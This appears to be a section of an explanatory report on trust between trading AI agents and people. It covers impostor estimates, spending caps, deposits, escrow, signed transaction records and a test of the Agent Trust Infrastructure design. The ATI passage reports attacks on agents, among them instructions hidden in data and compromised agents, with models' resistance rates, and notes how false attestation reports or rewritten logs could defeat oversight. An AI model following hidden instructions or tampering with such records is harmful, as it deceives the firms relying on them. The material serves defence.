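A researcher fears publishing a finding about agents that is really about people. The surest way to avoid this is to run the agents oneself, rather than test strangers, and log every prompt, model version and message. The researcher can then answer the fourth question from the logs. But a few hundred agents in a laboratory may not behave like those that strangers deploy.

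A researcher studying a public forum instead should work out how much the impostors could change the result. In the invented example, 4.3 per cent of the members are not agents. Suppose 30 per cent of members express some opinion. If every impostor holds it, the true share among agents is (30 − 4.3)/95.7, or about 27 per cent. If none does, it is 30/95.7, or about 31 per cent. Both figures are close to 30 per cent, so the finding holds in either case.

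Rare behaviour fails this test. If 3 per cent of members promote a cryptocurrency, all of them could be people. The most striking posts on a forum are often rare, so they need individual checking. Counting posts instead of members can make the problem worse, since a few busy impostors may write a large share of the posts.

The researcher shouldn't drop an account from the data just because it failed a check, since slow or supervised agents fail more often and may also behave differently. They can report the results with and without the doubtful accounts. If the forum changes its admission test during the study, the researcher has to estimate the share of impostors again.

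### Dealing with a counterpart of unknown nature

The maker often won't find out whether an AI or a person is choosing the messages, but it can still trade safely by limiting what it could lose. The simplest way is a spending limit. If chairs cost €140 each and the maker supplies at most 20 to a new customer before payment, one bad customer can take at most €2,800 worth of goods.

The limit has to apply to the owner, because keys are free. Otherwise, a fraudster with 50 new keys could order goods worth €140,000. If the maker can't identify owners, it can cap the total outstanding across all new customers. Reid and colleagues recommend similar hard caps on how fast an organisation's own agents act and how much they consume in total.

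Reputation is a poor substitute for these limits, because one agent can register several identities and have them praise each other (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists such attacks and gives members a reason to report bad experiences.

Deposits reduce the amount of trust the maker needs. Suppose 200 chairs sell for €28,000 and cost €20,000 to make, and that a dealer who disappears leaves the maker with chairs it can't resell. Let *p* be the probability of this and *D* the deposit, which the maker keeps. Accepting the order is worthwhile if

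(1 − *p*) × 8,000 > *p* × (20,000 − *D*)

With no deposit, *p* has to be below 29 per cent. A deposit of €10,000 raises that limit to 44 per cent, and with €20,000 the maker can't lose money. These figures are the same whether or not an AI placed the order.

A deposit exposes the dealer to a dishonest maker, so the two firms may prefer escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version for agents that hire each other to run computations. The hiring agent pays into a blockchain program that releases the money when the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. A cryptographic proof can't show that 200 chairs are undamaged, so somebody has to inspect them.

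The firms must then trust the inspector. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, considers escrow in which another agent judges the work. The seller could bribe this judge or secretly run it. An attacker could register many judges to improve the odds that the system picks one. The maker and the dealer could avoid most of these risks by naming a haulier or a surveyor they both know.

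According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), escrow, collateral and insurance determine when money moves and who bears the loss if a job fails, but they don't prevent the failure. The paper found no standard settlement procedure for agents' transactions and proposes one that covers escrow, collateral, claims, disputes and refunds.

Finally, there should be somebody to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a legal entity, the "A-corp", through which agents would do business. It compares verifying an agent's authority with the checks a bank makes before lending to a company. The bank looks the company up in the state register, identifies its managers and asks them to confirm that the applicant has authority. An agent would present a signed credential instead, and by the paper's estimate, checking it would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. But a registered company may own nothing, so the maker would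 still want a deposit or insurance from a company it didn't know.

### Records that both sides sign

A claim against the dealer is easier to win if the dealer can't deny placing the order. If each firm keeps only its own log, it can alter that log, and in a dispute each has only its own version as evidence. Business messaging systems have long used signed receipts, but these prove only that a message arrived. Under Mih's draft, the maker also signs a record of how it checked the order against its rules and what it then did. Each firm acknowledges the other's part of the record, but this confirms only receipt, so a firm can sign the acknowledgment and still dispute the outcome.

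Two requirements make the maker's record harder to falsify. The maker must include a hash of the complete set of rules in force at the time, so that it can't rewrite them after a dispute begins. It must also mark every rule as pass, fail or not evaluated, with a reason. If the maker left a rule against orders over €30,000 out of the results, an auditor with the rules could see that it was missing.

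The maker records refusals in the same way. If it declines an order and the dealer's agent acknowledges the refusal, the dealer can't later claim that the maker never answered. A long series of acknowledged refusals would also be evidence that the dealer's agent keeps making requests it shouldn't.

This requires a reliable link between each key and a firm, but nobody needs to know whether a model or a clerk placed the order. Mih calls identity "the floor" and leaves the task of establishing it to other standards. The draft rules out the common shortcut of accepting whatever key a stranger presents at first contact.

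There is no direct evidence yet that the procedure works in practice. The draft reports no trials and doesn't define the format of the messages, so two firms couldn't build compatible systems from it alone. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 20 January 2027. The signatures and hashes are well understood, but nobody has shown that firms would complete the exchange or that a court would find the records useful.

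### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain have tested a broader design called Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). Ordinary code outside the model checks the sender's key and certificate, then the model, tools and system prompt, and then every attempt to read or change a database. It records each permitted action in a signed log.

The checks on actions work the same way whether a model or a clerk wrote the request. A request from another organisation may read records but not change them, and the code won't process the same transaction twice. In the simulation, the first rule raised the failure rate of unauthorised changes from 16 to 71 per cent, and the second raised the failure rate of repeated transactions from 15 to 75 per cent. Some attacks still succeeded because each rule detects only a particular kind of database call.

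With all the checks on, the share of attacks that failed rose from 43 to 84 per cent across 14 types of attack. Ordinary tasks succeeded in 92 per cent of 90 trials, compared with 91 per cent before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less than a model takes to reply.

The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The full system stopped eight of the 14 attacks every time, including requests with no key. Four others showed no gain that Nguyen and Husain could attribute to the checks: a compromised agent, an insider copying records in bulk, instructions hidden in data, and the combining of private records from two offices. On average, 56 per cent of these four attacks failed without ATI and 58 per cent failed with it. A test with more attacks like these four would have produced a much less impressive overall figure.

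Without ATI, the models were an unreliable defence. Two of the five never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93 per cent of the time. All five are old or small by current standards, and newer models might refuse more attacks unaided.

The test also ran in one process on one computer, so the simulation compared the agent's settings directly, without sending a signed report over a network. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package that lets one firm check reports from another firm's agent, but they didn't use it to produce their results. The package relies on the caller's machine to report which model and prompt the agent is using. It can catch an unauthorised change if the machine reports accurately, but a dishonest operator can send a false report.

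The log also shows when an entry has been edited, but not when the most recent entries have been removed. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could rewrite the whole log. If each firm also kept the other's signed half of every transaction, as Mih proposes, entries missing from one firm's log would survive in the other's files.
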